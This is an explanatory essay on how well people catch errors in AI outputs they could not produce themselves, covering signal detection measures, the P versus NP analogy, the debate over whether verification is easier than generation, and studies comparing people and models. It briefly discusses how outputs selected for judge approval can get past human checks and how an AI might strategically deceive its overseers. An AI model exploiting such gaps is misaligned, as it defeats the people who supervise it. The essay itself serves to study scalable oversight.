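# How well people detect errors in AI outputs they could not produce themselves

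## Producing an answer, judging an answer, and two ways to judge wrongly

A person who cannot paint a convincing hand can still see at once that a painted hand has six fingers, because counting fingers takes none of the skill needed to paint them. Similarly, diners notice when a dish they could not have cooked is burnt, and concertgoers hear wrong notes on instruments they cannot play.

People's ordinary ability to judge work they could not produce has become more important because AI systems now write programs, essays and mathematical proofs that many of their recipients could not have written. Those people still have to decide whether to rely on the result. Researchers can measure how well they decide, but this requires a few distinctions that everyday talk about "spotting mistakes" does not make.

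*Generation* is producing an output, such as an answer, image, program or proof. *Discrimination* is telling whether a finished output is right or wrong, or which of several is right. *Critique* is saying what is wrong with an output. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a study from OpenAI, has an example of all three. The task is to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. Writing the summary, which places the story in a medieval kingdom, is generation. Answering "yes" when asked whether the summary has a flaw is discrimination. Pointing out that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game (the king turns out to be "Minecraft Steve") is critique.

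A reader can recognize that a text contains an error without being able to identify it. Many people have read a contract or an argument, felt sure that something was wrong, and been unable to say what. Saunders and colleagues measured a similar gap in language models. On summaries, their models were better at telling good answers from poor ones (discrimination) than at describing the flaws (critique), and the gap was about the same in larger and smaller models. On adding six-digit numbers, the models were better at critique than at discrimination. The scoring favors critique somewhat, because a checker removes invalid criticisms before they count. Since skill at discrimination doesn't reliably predict skill at critique, a study has to score them separately.

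The *judging advantage* is the amount by which a person's discrimination exceeds that person's generation on the same task. If someone solves 20% of a set of mathematics problems and correctly marks 70% of finished solutions as right or wrong, the advantage is not 50 points, because flipping a coin would mark about half the solutions correctly but solve none of the problems. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring both abilities on one scale. They had a model write two answers and choose the better one by its own judgment, then measured how much better the chosen answers were than its average answer. If the model's judgment is worthless, the chosen answers are no better than average. When a study of people reports only the two percentages, readers have to allow for the guessing rate themselves. The advantage also need not be positive, and Saunders and colleagues list among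 the limits of their approach that evaluating is not always easier than generating.

### Why AI developers depend on judging

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted it for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward in training. About an hour of such feedback was enough for a simulated robot to learn a backflip. For chatbots, raters compare two written answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often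 find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers have since added ratings by other AI models and rewards that a program can verify, but Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference data.

*Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge unaided. On such tasks, the human ratings used in RLHF become unreliable. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. A 2016 definition focused on making limited human attention go further, but the concern has since shifted to whether people can judge the work correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that better judges and better interfaces will probably not be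 enough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Noticing an error and guessing the origin

*Error detection* is noticing that the content of an output is wrong or impossible. *Origin detection* is telling whether an output came from an AI system or from a person or camera. They are easy to confuse because a sixth finger in a picture can be both an error and a sign that AI made the picture. But a photograph of someone who really has six fingers contains no error and was not made by AI, and a flawless AI portrait contains no error even though a viewer can still try to guess its origin. The distinction is even clearer for text, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it.

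Many studies of how well people "detect" AI content measure only origin detection. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) showed 165 participants 20 images at a time from a pool of 120 and asked which were real photographs and which came from the image generator Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This result doesn't show that people can't see errors in images, because Pavão deliberately chose difficult AI images, which may have contained few visible errors.

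The result also depends heavily on who is looking and at what. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a study in which people correctly labelled about 85% of AI portraits and 86% of real ones. Neither these figures nor Pavão's measure how often a viewer would notice an impossible shadow.

There is some overlap, because people often guess an image's origin from an error in it. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a survey in which people marked the spots in AI pictures that looked artificial and explained their choices. Its labels separate pictures with giveaways in the context, such as an object floating in defiance of gravity, from pictures with only visual artifacts as giveaways. A floating object is an error in the content, while an oddly smooth patch of skin is a clue to origin that doesn't make the content wrong.

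Faults do not prove that an output came from a machine either. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a training session that included real photographs with compression and focus faults, so that the analysts would not treat every blemish as a sign of AI generation. In the Turing-test experiments of *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), interrogators distinguished human replies from those of GPT-4 and GPT-5 better than chance, but the correct answer for a false reply from a human was still "human". Origin studies bear on error detection only to the extent that errors revealed the origin.

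### Two mistakes and two measures

Someone judging an output can accept a wrong one, which is a *false acceptance*, or reject a right one, which is a *false rejection*. (Some papers call false acceptance a "false positive", which is confusing because someone looking for errors would expect a "positive" to be an output flagged as wrong.) A false acceptance leaves an error in place, such as a bug in a program. When a correct answer is rejected, it goes to waste, and the person may go on believing something untrue.

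Anyone can avoid one of these mistakes completely by always making the other. A judge who flags everything never misses an error, so the share of errors a judge catches is not a measure of skill by itself. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" to every face. The participant could have perfect memory, or could have amnesia and a habit of saying yes. The test must also include new faces to distinguish these possibilities, and Wixted calls leaving them out a surprisingly common mistake. A study of AI outputs would make the same mistake if it planted an error in every program and counted how many the reviewers found.

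Signal detection theory, the framework that Wixted describes, deals with this by splitting performance into two numbers. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In this theory, every output gives the judge a weaker or stronger impression that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some right outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The judge sets a threshold and flags every output whose impression is above it. The two numbers are the distance between the average impressions for right and wrong outputs, and the position of the threshold.

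Let $H$ be the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags as wrong, and $F$ the share of right outputs that the judge flags as wrong. The rate of false acceptance is then $1 - H$, and the rate of false rejection is $F$. Sensitivity ($d'$) and criterion ($c$) are, in the form that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z(p)$ gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the middle, so $z(0.50) = 0$. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the middle, so $z(0.84) \approx 1$, and by symmetry $z(0.16) \approx -1$. The same rise in $p$ increases $z$ more towards the ends of the curve. Going from 50% to 60% adds about 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.1, which fits the intuition that the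 last few errors are the hard ones to detect.

A judge who flags right and wrong outputs equally often has $d' = 0$, whatever that rate is. The criterion $c$ is zero when the threshold sits midway between the two groups. A positive $c$ means the judge leans towards accepting outputs, and a negative $c$ means the judge leans towards flagging them. The formulas assume two bell curves of the same width, which real judgments may not follow. They also fail when a judge catches every error or never flags a right output, because $z$ is then infinite. A common fix is to count 20 catches out of 20 as 19.5.

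Percent correct mixes how well people can tell two things apart with how readily they give one of the answers. One of Wixted's hypothetical participants recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones, for 84% correct. Another recognises 98% and wrongly "recognises" 50%, for 74% correct. Their memories are about equally good, since $d'$ is about 2 for both. The second participant scores lower only because they say "old" more readily.

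The same check can also show that an improvement is real. After training, the intelligence analysts' $d'$ rose by 0.36, while the shift in $c$ was small and not statistically significant. This suggests that they didn't just learn to say "AI" more often, as they might have after seeing 50 AI images and only 7 real ones in training.

In another origin study, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people correctly identified about 80% of real images in both everyday scenes and special scenarios, but they identified only 58% of AI images in everyday scenes and 40% in special scenarios. With "AI" as the thing to flag, those averages imply a $d'$ of about 1.05 for everyday scenes and 0.56 for special scenarios, with a lean towards answering "real" in both. Overall accuracy on the special scenarios was 59.5%, only slightly above chance, but someone guessing without a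 lean would not have got 79% of the real images right.

### An invented reader

In an invented example, a reader judges 100 wrong and 100 right outputs on ordinary questions, then 100 of each on counterintuitive questions, where the right answer contradicts what most people expect and the wrong answers sound just as strange.

| | Ordinary questions | Counterintuitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that the reader flags ($H$) | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
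| Right outputs that the reader flags ($F$) | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| False acceptances | 20 | 5 |
| False rejections | 10 | 50 |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 2.12 | 1.64 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0.22 | −0.82 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 72.5% |

For ordinary questions, $z(0.80) \approx 0.84$ and $z(0.10) \approx -1.28$, so $d' \approx 2.12$ and $c \approx 0.22$. For counterintuitive questions, $z(0.95) \approx 1.64$ and $z(0.50) = 0$, so $d' \approx 1.64$ and $c \approx -0.82$. The reader catches more errors on the counterintuitive questions but still judges worse, because they also reject half of the correct answers.

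The drop in sensitivity and the shift in criterion both contribute to the fall in accuracy. Accuracy would have been about 79% if only sensitivity had dropped, and about 78% if only the criterion had moved. To improve, a reader with low sensitivity needs better evidence or more knowledge, while a reader with a strongly negative criterion needs a reason to stop treating strangeness as a fault.

Accuracy also depends on how many of the outputs are wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, the reader does worse on the counterintuitive questions. If 90% of the outputs were wrong, the same reader would score 81% on the ordinary questions and 90.5% on the counterintuitive ones, despite rejecting half of the correct outputs on the counterintuitive ones. The two scores are equal when about 73% of the outputs are wrong. For each type of question, $H$, $F$, $d'$ and $c$ stay the same whatever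 the share of wrong outputs.

In the side-by-side comparisons of RLHF, raters pick whichever output looks better, so they have no threshold to set. This removes a general bias towards accepting or flagging outputs, but not a bias that depends on content, such as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. If the correct answer is surprising and the wrong one familiar, a rater who distrusts surprises will pick the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but a shared distrust of surprising answers biases every comparison of that kind in the same direction.

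## When judging is easier than producing

Some tasks take far less work to check than to do. Wei gives sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A solver has to test many candidate numbers against the rules, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by checking its rows, columns and boxes. Computer scientists have defined this difference precisely, and AI researchers draw on their work when they argue about whether people can supervise systems that outperform them.

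### A guest list, P and NP

Suppose a host can invite any of four people, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev, but has to meet six conditions:

1. Ann or Ben comes.
2. Ben stays away or Cara comes.
3. Ben stays away or Dev comes.
4. Cara stays away or Dev stays away.
5. Ann stays away or Dev stays away.
6. Ben, Cara or Dev comes.

Each "or" allows more than one part to be true. This is a small *satisfiability* problem, and its conditions are *clauses*. With $A$ for "Ann comes", $\lnot A$ for "Ann stays away", $\lor$ for "or" and $\land$ for "and", it reads

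$$(A \lor B) \land (\lnot B \lor C) \land (\lnot B \lor D) \land (\lnot C \lor \lnot D) \land (\lnot A \lor \lnot D) \land (B \lor C \lor D).$$

Four people who can each come or stay away make $2^4 = 16$ possible guest lists. A host who tries them in a fixed order (nobody, Dev, Cara, Cara and Dev, Ben, and so on) reaches the only list that works, Ann and Cara, on the eleventh try. Checking that list takes one pass through the conditions. Ann's presence meets condition 1, Ben's absence meets 2 and 3, Dev's absence meets 4 and 5, and Cara's presence meets 6. Checking a wrong list can take even less work, because the host can stop at the first failed condition, which is condition 4 for the list of Ben, Cara and Dev.

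The host could also find the list by reasoning. If Ben came, Cara and Dev would both have to come, which condition 4 forbids. So Ben stays away, which means Ann comes, Dev stays away and Cara comes. Programs for satisfiability problems use shortcuts like this to solve many large puzzles, but nobody has found a method that is sure to be fast on every puzzle. With 100 guests there are about $10^{30}$ lists, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But checking one list against 400 conditions that each mention three guests would take at most 1,200 lookups.

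*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, in the same sense. "Does any guest list work?" is in NP because a working list proves the "yes". Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check a "yes" by solving the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP also contains problems outside P, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

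NP guarantees easy checking only when the answer is "yes". If no guest list worked, the host would have no equally short way to prove it, as far as anyone knows. Problems for which every "no" is quick to check make up the class co-NP. Similarly, someone checking a program can prove that it has a bug with one failing input, but can't rule out bugs with one successful run.

Saunders and colleagues use these classes as an analogy for training AI models, treating a person as a computer with limited time and a model as a computer without limits. A model that learns by copying people can only solve problems in P, because people have to solve a problem before they can demonstrate a solution. A model that learns from people's judgments, as in RLHF, can solve problems in NP and co-NP, because people only have to check its answers.

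The analogy is loose, though. P and NP describe how work grows with the size of a problem, and a check that is fast for a computer, such as one pass through a million lines of code, would take a person far too long. Raters comparing two essays also don't usually have a list of clauses to check.

### Which ability tends to be stronger

For many tasks, Saunders and colleagues expect writing a good answer (generation) to be at least as hard as telling that an answer is wrong (discrimination). They also expect explaining what is wrong with an answer (critique) to be at least as hard as discrimination. Most people, for example, can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photograph of a cat doesn't show a dog.

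They don't expect either generation or critique to always be easier. Someone may know how to smile well for a camera but be unable to say why another person's smile looks false. Criticising a bad plot, though, tends to be easier than writing a good one.

How much easier it is to judge an answer than to produce one depends on the task, as Saunders and colleagues illustrate with hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code that looks random. Computing the hash of a given text is quick, but the obvious way to check the result is to compute it again, which takes just as much work. Inverting a hash, which means finding a text that produces a given code, is much harder to do than to check. With a well-designed function, no known method is much better than trying one text after another, while checking a proposed text takes a single computation.

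A good judge can also make up for a weak producer. If someone can recognise a right answer, they can make many attempts and keep the one that passes, as the host did with the guest lists. Saunders and colleagues describe the gap as computational because more attempts can close it. But this only works if one of the attempts is right and the judge doesn't accept a wrong one first.

Their own experiments with language models only partly fit the expected order. The models were better at discrimination than at critique on satisfiability puzzles, where a critique names a clause that fails, but they were better at critique on multiple-choice reading questions. The scoring favoured critique on the reading questions, as it did on the addition problems, so these reversals are weak evidence that explaining a flaw can be easier than noticing one.

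### Leike's claim

Jan Leike, a co-author of both that study and the 2017 paper on RLHF, lists "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of his five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He calls it a very general principle that holds across many domains, including alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend).

The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. According to the talk, people would struggle to evaluate the code reliably, because it might contain many subtle bugs and people are not good at finding them all. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it.

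In this example, the person's task has changed from "Is this program correct?" to "Is this a bug?" The second model makes a claim about one place in the code, and the person judges that claim. This helps in much the same way as the single failing clause in the guest list. It doesn't help if the second model finds nothing, because the person then has to trust that the code has no bugs.

### Wentworth's objection

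The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the general claim that verification is easier than generation rests on a biased sample of problems. He says people who know about P and NP get their intuition from problems in NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. They can conclude only that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy, which he considers much less impressive.

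His counterexample is the halting problem, which asks whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Writing a program that stops is trivial, for instance one that prints a word and ends, but no method can correctly verify for every program whether it stops.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) extends the objection to ordinary purchases. He predicts that a close study of almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard, chair, refrigerator or water bottle, would turn up flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't notice these flaws when he bought the objects, so the manufacturers had little reason to remove them. He expects that AI systems doing alignment research would likewise give people work that is bad in ways they don't know to look for.

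In the discussion below the post, he gives examples of practical goals that fall outside NP. He can't write a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for him by his own long-term values. Even a mathematical proof wouldn't settle the matter, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions are right. He can't tell from a biology paper alone whether its result is correct, though he could look for signs of made-up data. Tools exist for proving that a large piece of code from a contractor meets a specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the code.

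### What the replies established

The halting example drew several objections. One commenter under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* says most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people can recognize software that is useful to them even if they couldn't write it. The commenter compares the halting problem to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and a definition of "tall". A customer who gets such a pile can ask for a taller one, just as a customer who can't tell whether a program stops can ask for a simpler one.

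Others think Wentworth misunderstands what verification means. For problems in NP, the judge checks evidence for an answer, so whoever supplies a program should also supply a proof that it stops.

With prime numbers, whether judging is easier than producing depends on what comes with the answer. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that finding the two 1,000-digit primes behind a given product is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second. A commenter under Wentworth's post gives a reverse case, in which multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who receives only the product would find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the maker also hands over the two primes, confirming it is easy.

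The proof requirement is a theoretical answer to the halting example, but it is less useful for refrigerators or biology papers, where nobody can supply a conclusive proof.

Wentworth responds to the everyday examples by saying that people tend to delegate the kind of work they can check. He also says that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried the death penalty. The commenter replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under such a penalty either, and that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

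The two sides are partly talking about different standards. A reviewer who has a 95% chance of catching each bug, independently of the others, will catch all ten bugs in a program about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$) and all fifty in a larger one about 8% of the time. That may be good enough for an app with frequent updates, but not for a system in which one remaining bug is fatal.

The commenter concedes that verifying that software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. But confirming a specific, correct claim about a vulnerability is usually easy, so the commenter asks for a vulnerability that would be hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Winning entries in the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, didn't qualify, because laypeople could recognise the attack fairly quickly once someone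 showed it to them. Wentworth answers that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common. The commenter points out that, in software, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by carrying out the attack.

This exchange supports Leike's example better than his general principle. It gives good reason to think people can confirm bugs that someone else has found. But another commenter asks how repeating the process would ever lead to a trustworthy statement that no problems remain, and nobody in the thread answers. Wentworth's other evidence is that juries are unreliable, which he takes to mean that ordinary people often can't follow a correct objection even when a lawyer explains it. This evidence is fairly weak because, as someone else notes, courts may explain the criteria badly or jurors may ignore them.

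### Did Wentworth describe Christiano correctly?

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 RLHF paper, considers verification generally easy, not just easier than generation. Wentworth traces many of their disagreements to this view, including whether people can hand over alignment research to AI systems. He thinks the view is almost certainly wrong, but that outsourcing most alignment work might still succeed.

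Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, replies that this doesn't describe Christiano's views well. According to Xu, Christiano thinks it is hard to verify whether a job candidate is any good, which someone who thought verification was easy in general would not. Xu also accuses Wentworth of defending the modest claim that some properties are hard to verify while relying on the bold claim that most important properties are. Wentworth denies needing the bold claim. He argues that if an AI system has even one property that people must verify to survive but can't, such as whether it is strategically deceiving them, they can't hand over the work of making that system safe.

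Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, objects that Wentworth has changed the claim. He says a refrigerator's flaws are relevant only if making a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. He concedes that he and Christiano may be fooling themselves about where their intuitions come from, but says his views on AI don't depend much on verification being easy.

Christiano didn't reply under the post, and Wentworth had presented his description as a guess. Based on the thread, Xu and Shah probably have the stronger argument. They claim only that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy.

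But the comparison alone isn't enough to decide whether to rely on a judge. A person who could never have written a program but spots its errors slightly better than chance has a judging advantage, yet is still a poor safeguard. Shah is right about what the slogan claims, but Wentworth is right that people who delegate important work need more than it provides.

### When a judge can expect an advantage

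The judge needs a clear standard, such as the guest list's six conditions, which define what counts as right. A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* distinguishes this kind of problem from choosing a refrigerator. Some formal problems are probably outside NP but still have an exact standard, such as counting how many guest lists work. Anyone can describe a slow method for that, which is to try every list and count the ones that work. Nobody can describe any method, fast or slow, for choosing the refrigerator, so the distinction between P and NP doesn't apply. Saunders and colleagues mention a related difficulty with asking an AI how to solve climate change. Evaluating the answer may raise complex economic questions, which may depend on climate predictions.

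The errors also have to be visible in the output. Replying to Wentworth's household examples, another commenter says that they can tell that a chair is comfortable, a water bottle is watertight and a pepper grinder grinds pepper, though they couldn't make any of these things. These are fair examples of a judging advantage, since a short trial reveals the faults. Wentworth answers that his neck gets sore after hours at a badly arranged desk, and that he has to investigate to work out why. In Wei's example, a team needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether the site works. However, a visitor can't tell from the screen whether it stores passwords safely.

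Sometimes even a failure doesn't show where the error is. Wentworth imagines 100 workers each making part of a product that fails if any of them makes a mistake. When it fails, the worker who built the backup yellow connector still doesn't know whether the connector caused the failure.

Checking is also easier when the judge can check one small piece at a time and when sound pieces add up to a sound whole. The host can check each clause without thinking about the others. A programmer in the same discussion describes work that only partly allows this. If a colleague writes the next step of the programmer's unfinished plan, the programmer gets lost and would rather have done it alone. A complete feature is much faster to review than to write. But whether it was the right feature is harder to judge, because that depends on the plan for the whole project, and whether the project was right depends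 on the company's direction.

Finally, the chance that a wrong output gets past a judge depends on how the maker chose it. If a judge accepts only 1% of wrong outputs, one submitted at random will usually be rejected. But a maker who can test 100 wrong outputs against the judge's standards has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$), and can submit that one. The judge is then more likely to be fooled because the outputs they see are no longer typical, not because their judgment is worse. Any process that selects outputs by whether the judge approves of them can have this effect, even if the maker doesn't intend to deceive.

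Judges can protect themselves by limiting what they accept. As a commenter under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out, most websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. They offer a simpler format that leaves less room for harm. A judge can likewise send back a program that is too hard to follow. But the judge will then also send back some correct work, including work that is hard to follow because the problem itself is hard.

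## Experiments comparing people as producers and as judges

Experiments can test whether people judge better than they produce by having them both do a task and judge answers to it. Few experiments involving AI do this cleanly. The best-known one compares people with AI systems and was designed mainly to study the systems.

### People against GPT-4

In 2023, AI models could produce in seconds a story or picture that might take a skilled person hours, yet they made mistakes about such work that most laypeople wouldn't make. West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without first learning to understand it, whereas people nearly always need the understanding first. With $g$ for how well someone generates on a task $t$ and $u$ for how well they understand it, the hypothesis is

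$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon.$$

A person who produces outputs as well as the model does should understand the task better than the model, by at least a reasonably large margin $\epsilon$.

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so the team used two tests. In the *selective* test, the judge picks the right answer from several candidates. One item says that Austin had a rough day at work, went to a bar and had a drink, and asks why. GPT-4 wrote a sensible answer, that Austin probably wanted to relax. But when given the options "settle down", "go to the bar" and "order a drink", it chose "go to the bar", which describes what Austin did rather than why.

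In the *interrogative* test, the judge answers questions about a finished output. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house. When asked how many designs the friends sketched, it answered that the story mentions only one.

The team ran the selective test on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summarisation, reading comprehension, common sense and whether one statement follows from another. On 10 of them, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at generation but trailed them at discrimination. Both models did so on 7.

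GPT-4 was much worse at picking the correct option when the errors in the wrong ones were subtle. On one summarisation dataset, it scored 100% when the wrong options were summaries of unrelated documents, but 19% when they were plausible summaries with a few false details. People stayed accurate on the harder version. With five or fewer options, 19% is worse than random guessing.

How the team made the subtle options may help explain this. According to the appendix of the study's first version, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), the team swapped up to two names or similar details in the source document and had GPT-4 write from the altered text. To answer correctly, GPT-4 therefore had to choose a person's summary over a false one in its own style. The team built such options for only two of the 13 datasets, so the drop to 19% is weak evidence about discrimination in general.

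In the image experiments, people and models chose which of two images matched a caption. People were right 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. CLIP and OpenCLIP, programs that score how well an image fits a text, were right about 79% to 86% of the time in the versions the team singled out. The gap widened when both images came from the same caption and one contained a subtle mistake. On captions with complicated combinations of objects, people scored 94% and OpenCLIP 69%. These scores correspond to a sensitivity of about 2.2 for people and 0.7 for OpenCLIP, using the formula for a choice between two items, $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct choices.

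On tasks with precise rules, however, GPT-4 was often better at checking its sentences than at writing them. One such task was to write a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math". This fits the earlier point that a judge needs a clear standard, since a judge can check these rules by counting words but has no similar procedure for checking whether a summary is faithful.

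### How far the human scores can be trusted

West and colleagues never measured how much better any individual person was at judging than at producing. In the language tasks, the human score for generation is how often crowd workers rated the datasets' existing human-written reference answers as correct. Other crowd workers did the discrimination tasks. For images, the team assumed that an average person could not match Midjourney, the image generator in the study. The assumption is reasonable, but it means that the team did not measure how large the human gap between making and judging images is. In the interrogative test, the team also assumed that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

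The human scores for discrimination are also somewhat higher than a typical person would get. The team chose the 130 best workers from a paid qualifying round. For the language tasks, it counted the majority vote of three workers as one human answer, but it did not combine GPT-4's answers this way. If each worker is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

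The team also filtered the images with subtle mistakes, having three workers check each one and keeping only those on which the workers agreed. Mistakes that people tend to overlook were therefore unlikely to enter the test, so the 94% figure describes how well people detect mistakes that others have already noticed.

Workers also judged whether the models' outputs were good. If they missed an error in one of GPT-4's answers, that answer counted as successfully generated. Some of the models' apparent lead in generation could therefore come from errors the workers missed.

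Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-[In]Correct*, had models choose among their own answers instead of using human ratings, much as Saunders and colleagues had done. In 54 of 56 tests, the answers a model chose were not reliably better than ones picked at random. On school mathematics problems, for example, Llama 2 70B scored 44.0% with random picks and 46.2% with its own choices, a gain that could easily be luck. The smallest Llama 2 model's score on trivia questions fell from 37.1% with random picks to 20.2% with its own choices.

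These results don't rule out some judging advantage for the models, since every sampled answer to some questions may have been wrong. They also don't show that people would do better, because no people took the test.

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so neither shows how current models compare with people. In the 2026 portrait study described earlier, frontier models did better than young adults at telling AI portraits from real ones. But a model could excel at this kind of origin detection without being any better at noticing a false detail in a summary.

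### Bicycles and pennies

Nearly everyone can recognise a bicycle, but few people can draw one well. This gap is weak evidence that people are much better at judging than at producing, because recognising a bicycle only requires telling it from other things. Telling a working bicycle from one that could never work is much harder.

In experiments published in 2006, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool compared how well people could draw the parts of a bicycle with how well they could recognize them. Participants received a sketch of a bicycle missing its pedals, chain and part of its frame, and drew them in. Then, for each part, they tried to pick the correct version from four pictures. A drawing counted as wrong only if the mistake would seriously impair the bicycle, so wobbly lines didn't matter. A common mistake was to run the chain around both wheels, where it would have to stretch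 whenever the rider steered.

| Participants | At least one error in drawing | At least one error in choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% |
| 94 non-experts, told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% |
| 58 non-experts who could look at a real bicycle | 16% | 12% |

Choosing the correct picture from four was hardly easier than drawing, and for the frame it was harder. In the first group, 12% drew the frame wrongly, but 26% chose a wrong picture of it. For the chain, 36% drew it wrongly and 28% chose wrongly, but guessing could explain that difference. A person who guesses among four pictures is right a quarter of the time. If everyone who didn't know where the chain goes guessed evenly, then about 37% didn't know ($0.28 / 0.75 \approx 0.37$), which is close to the 36% who drew it wrongly.

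Unfamiliarity doesn't explain these errors well. Across the experiments, 97% of the participants who rarely or never cycled had learned to ride, and 45% owned a bicycle. Poor drawing doesn't explain them either, because people who could look at a real bicycle made about as few errors as the experts. Everyone drew before choosing, which weakens the design because some people may have picked the picture that matched their own mistaken drawing.

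A participant who couldn't remember where the chain goes might still have reasoned that it can't go around both wheels, because the front wheel has to turn for steering. The second group heard a broad hint to think about things like what the chain does and how the rider steers, but did no better than the first. This suggests that people may miss an error even when they know enough to find it by reasoning.

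In *Long-Term Memory for a Common Object*, Nickerson and Adams (1979) found a similar result when they tested how well people remember the United States penny. Participants drew it from memory, drew it using a list of its features, picked its features from a longer list, said what was wrong with a faulty drawing, and looked for the correct drawing among incorrect ones. These tasks cover generation, critique and discrimination, and people did surprisingly badly on all of them. The typical participant drawing from memory put only three of the coin's eight main features in the right place.

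According to *how well do you know the penny*, a post by iceman on a sports website, a little over 40% of participants picked the right coin from 15 designs. If the figure is right, most people failed, but they did far better than the 7% or so expected from guessing. The percentage also depends on how closely the wrong designs resembled a real penny.

People seem to fail because they never stored the coin's details. A Macmillan textbook caption, *An Example of Encoding Failure*, attributes this to most people having no interest in a coin's exact features. *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Understudied U.S. Coins* supports this explanation, since participants who studied an unfamiliar dime for one minute later recalled it better than the penny they had handled for years.

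People may instead have a rough idea of coins in general. In *A schema for common cents*, Rubin and Kontis (1983) had 125 undergraduates draw a penny, nickel, dime and quarter from memory. The most typical remembered version of the heads side was the same for all four coins. Another 75 students invented a coin worth 2, 7 or 20 cents, and their typical design also matched it. This shared image differs from the real coins and isn't an average of them. A judge who compares a coin with such an image may accept a wrong coin that resembles it and reject a real one that doesn't.

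People can spot a sixth finger because they know that a hand has five. But the bicycle and penny experiments show that years of exposure to an object don't guarantee such knowledge, even when people would confidently say they know what it looks like.

### Rejecting one's own argument

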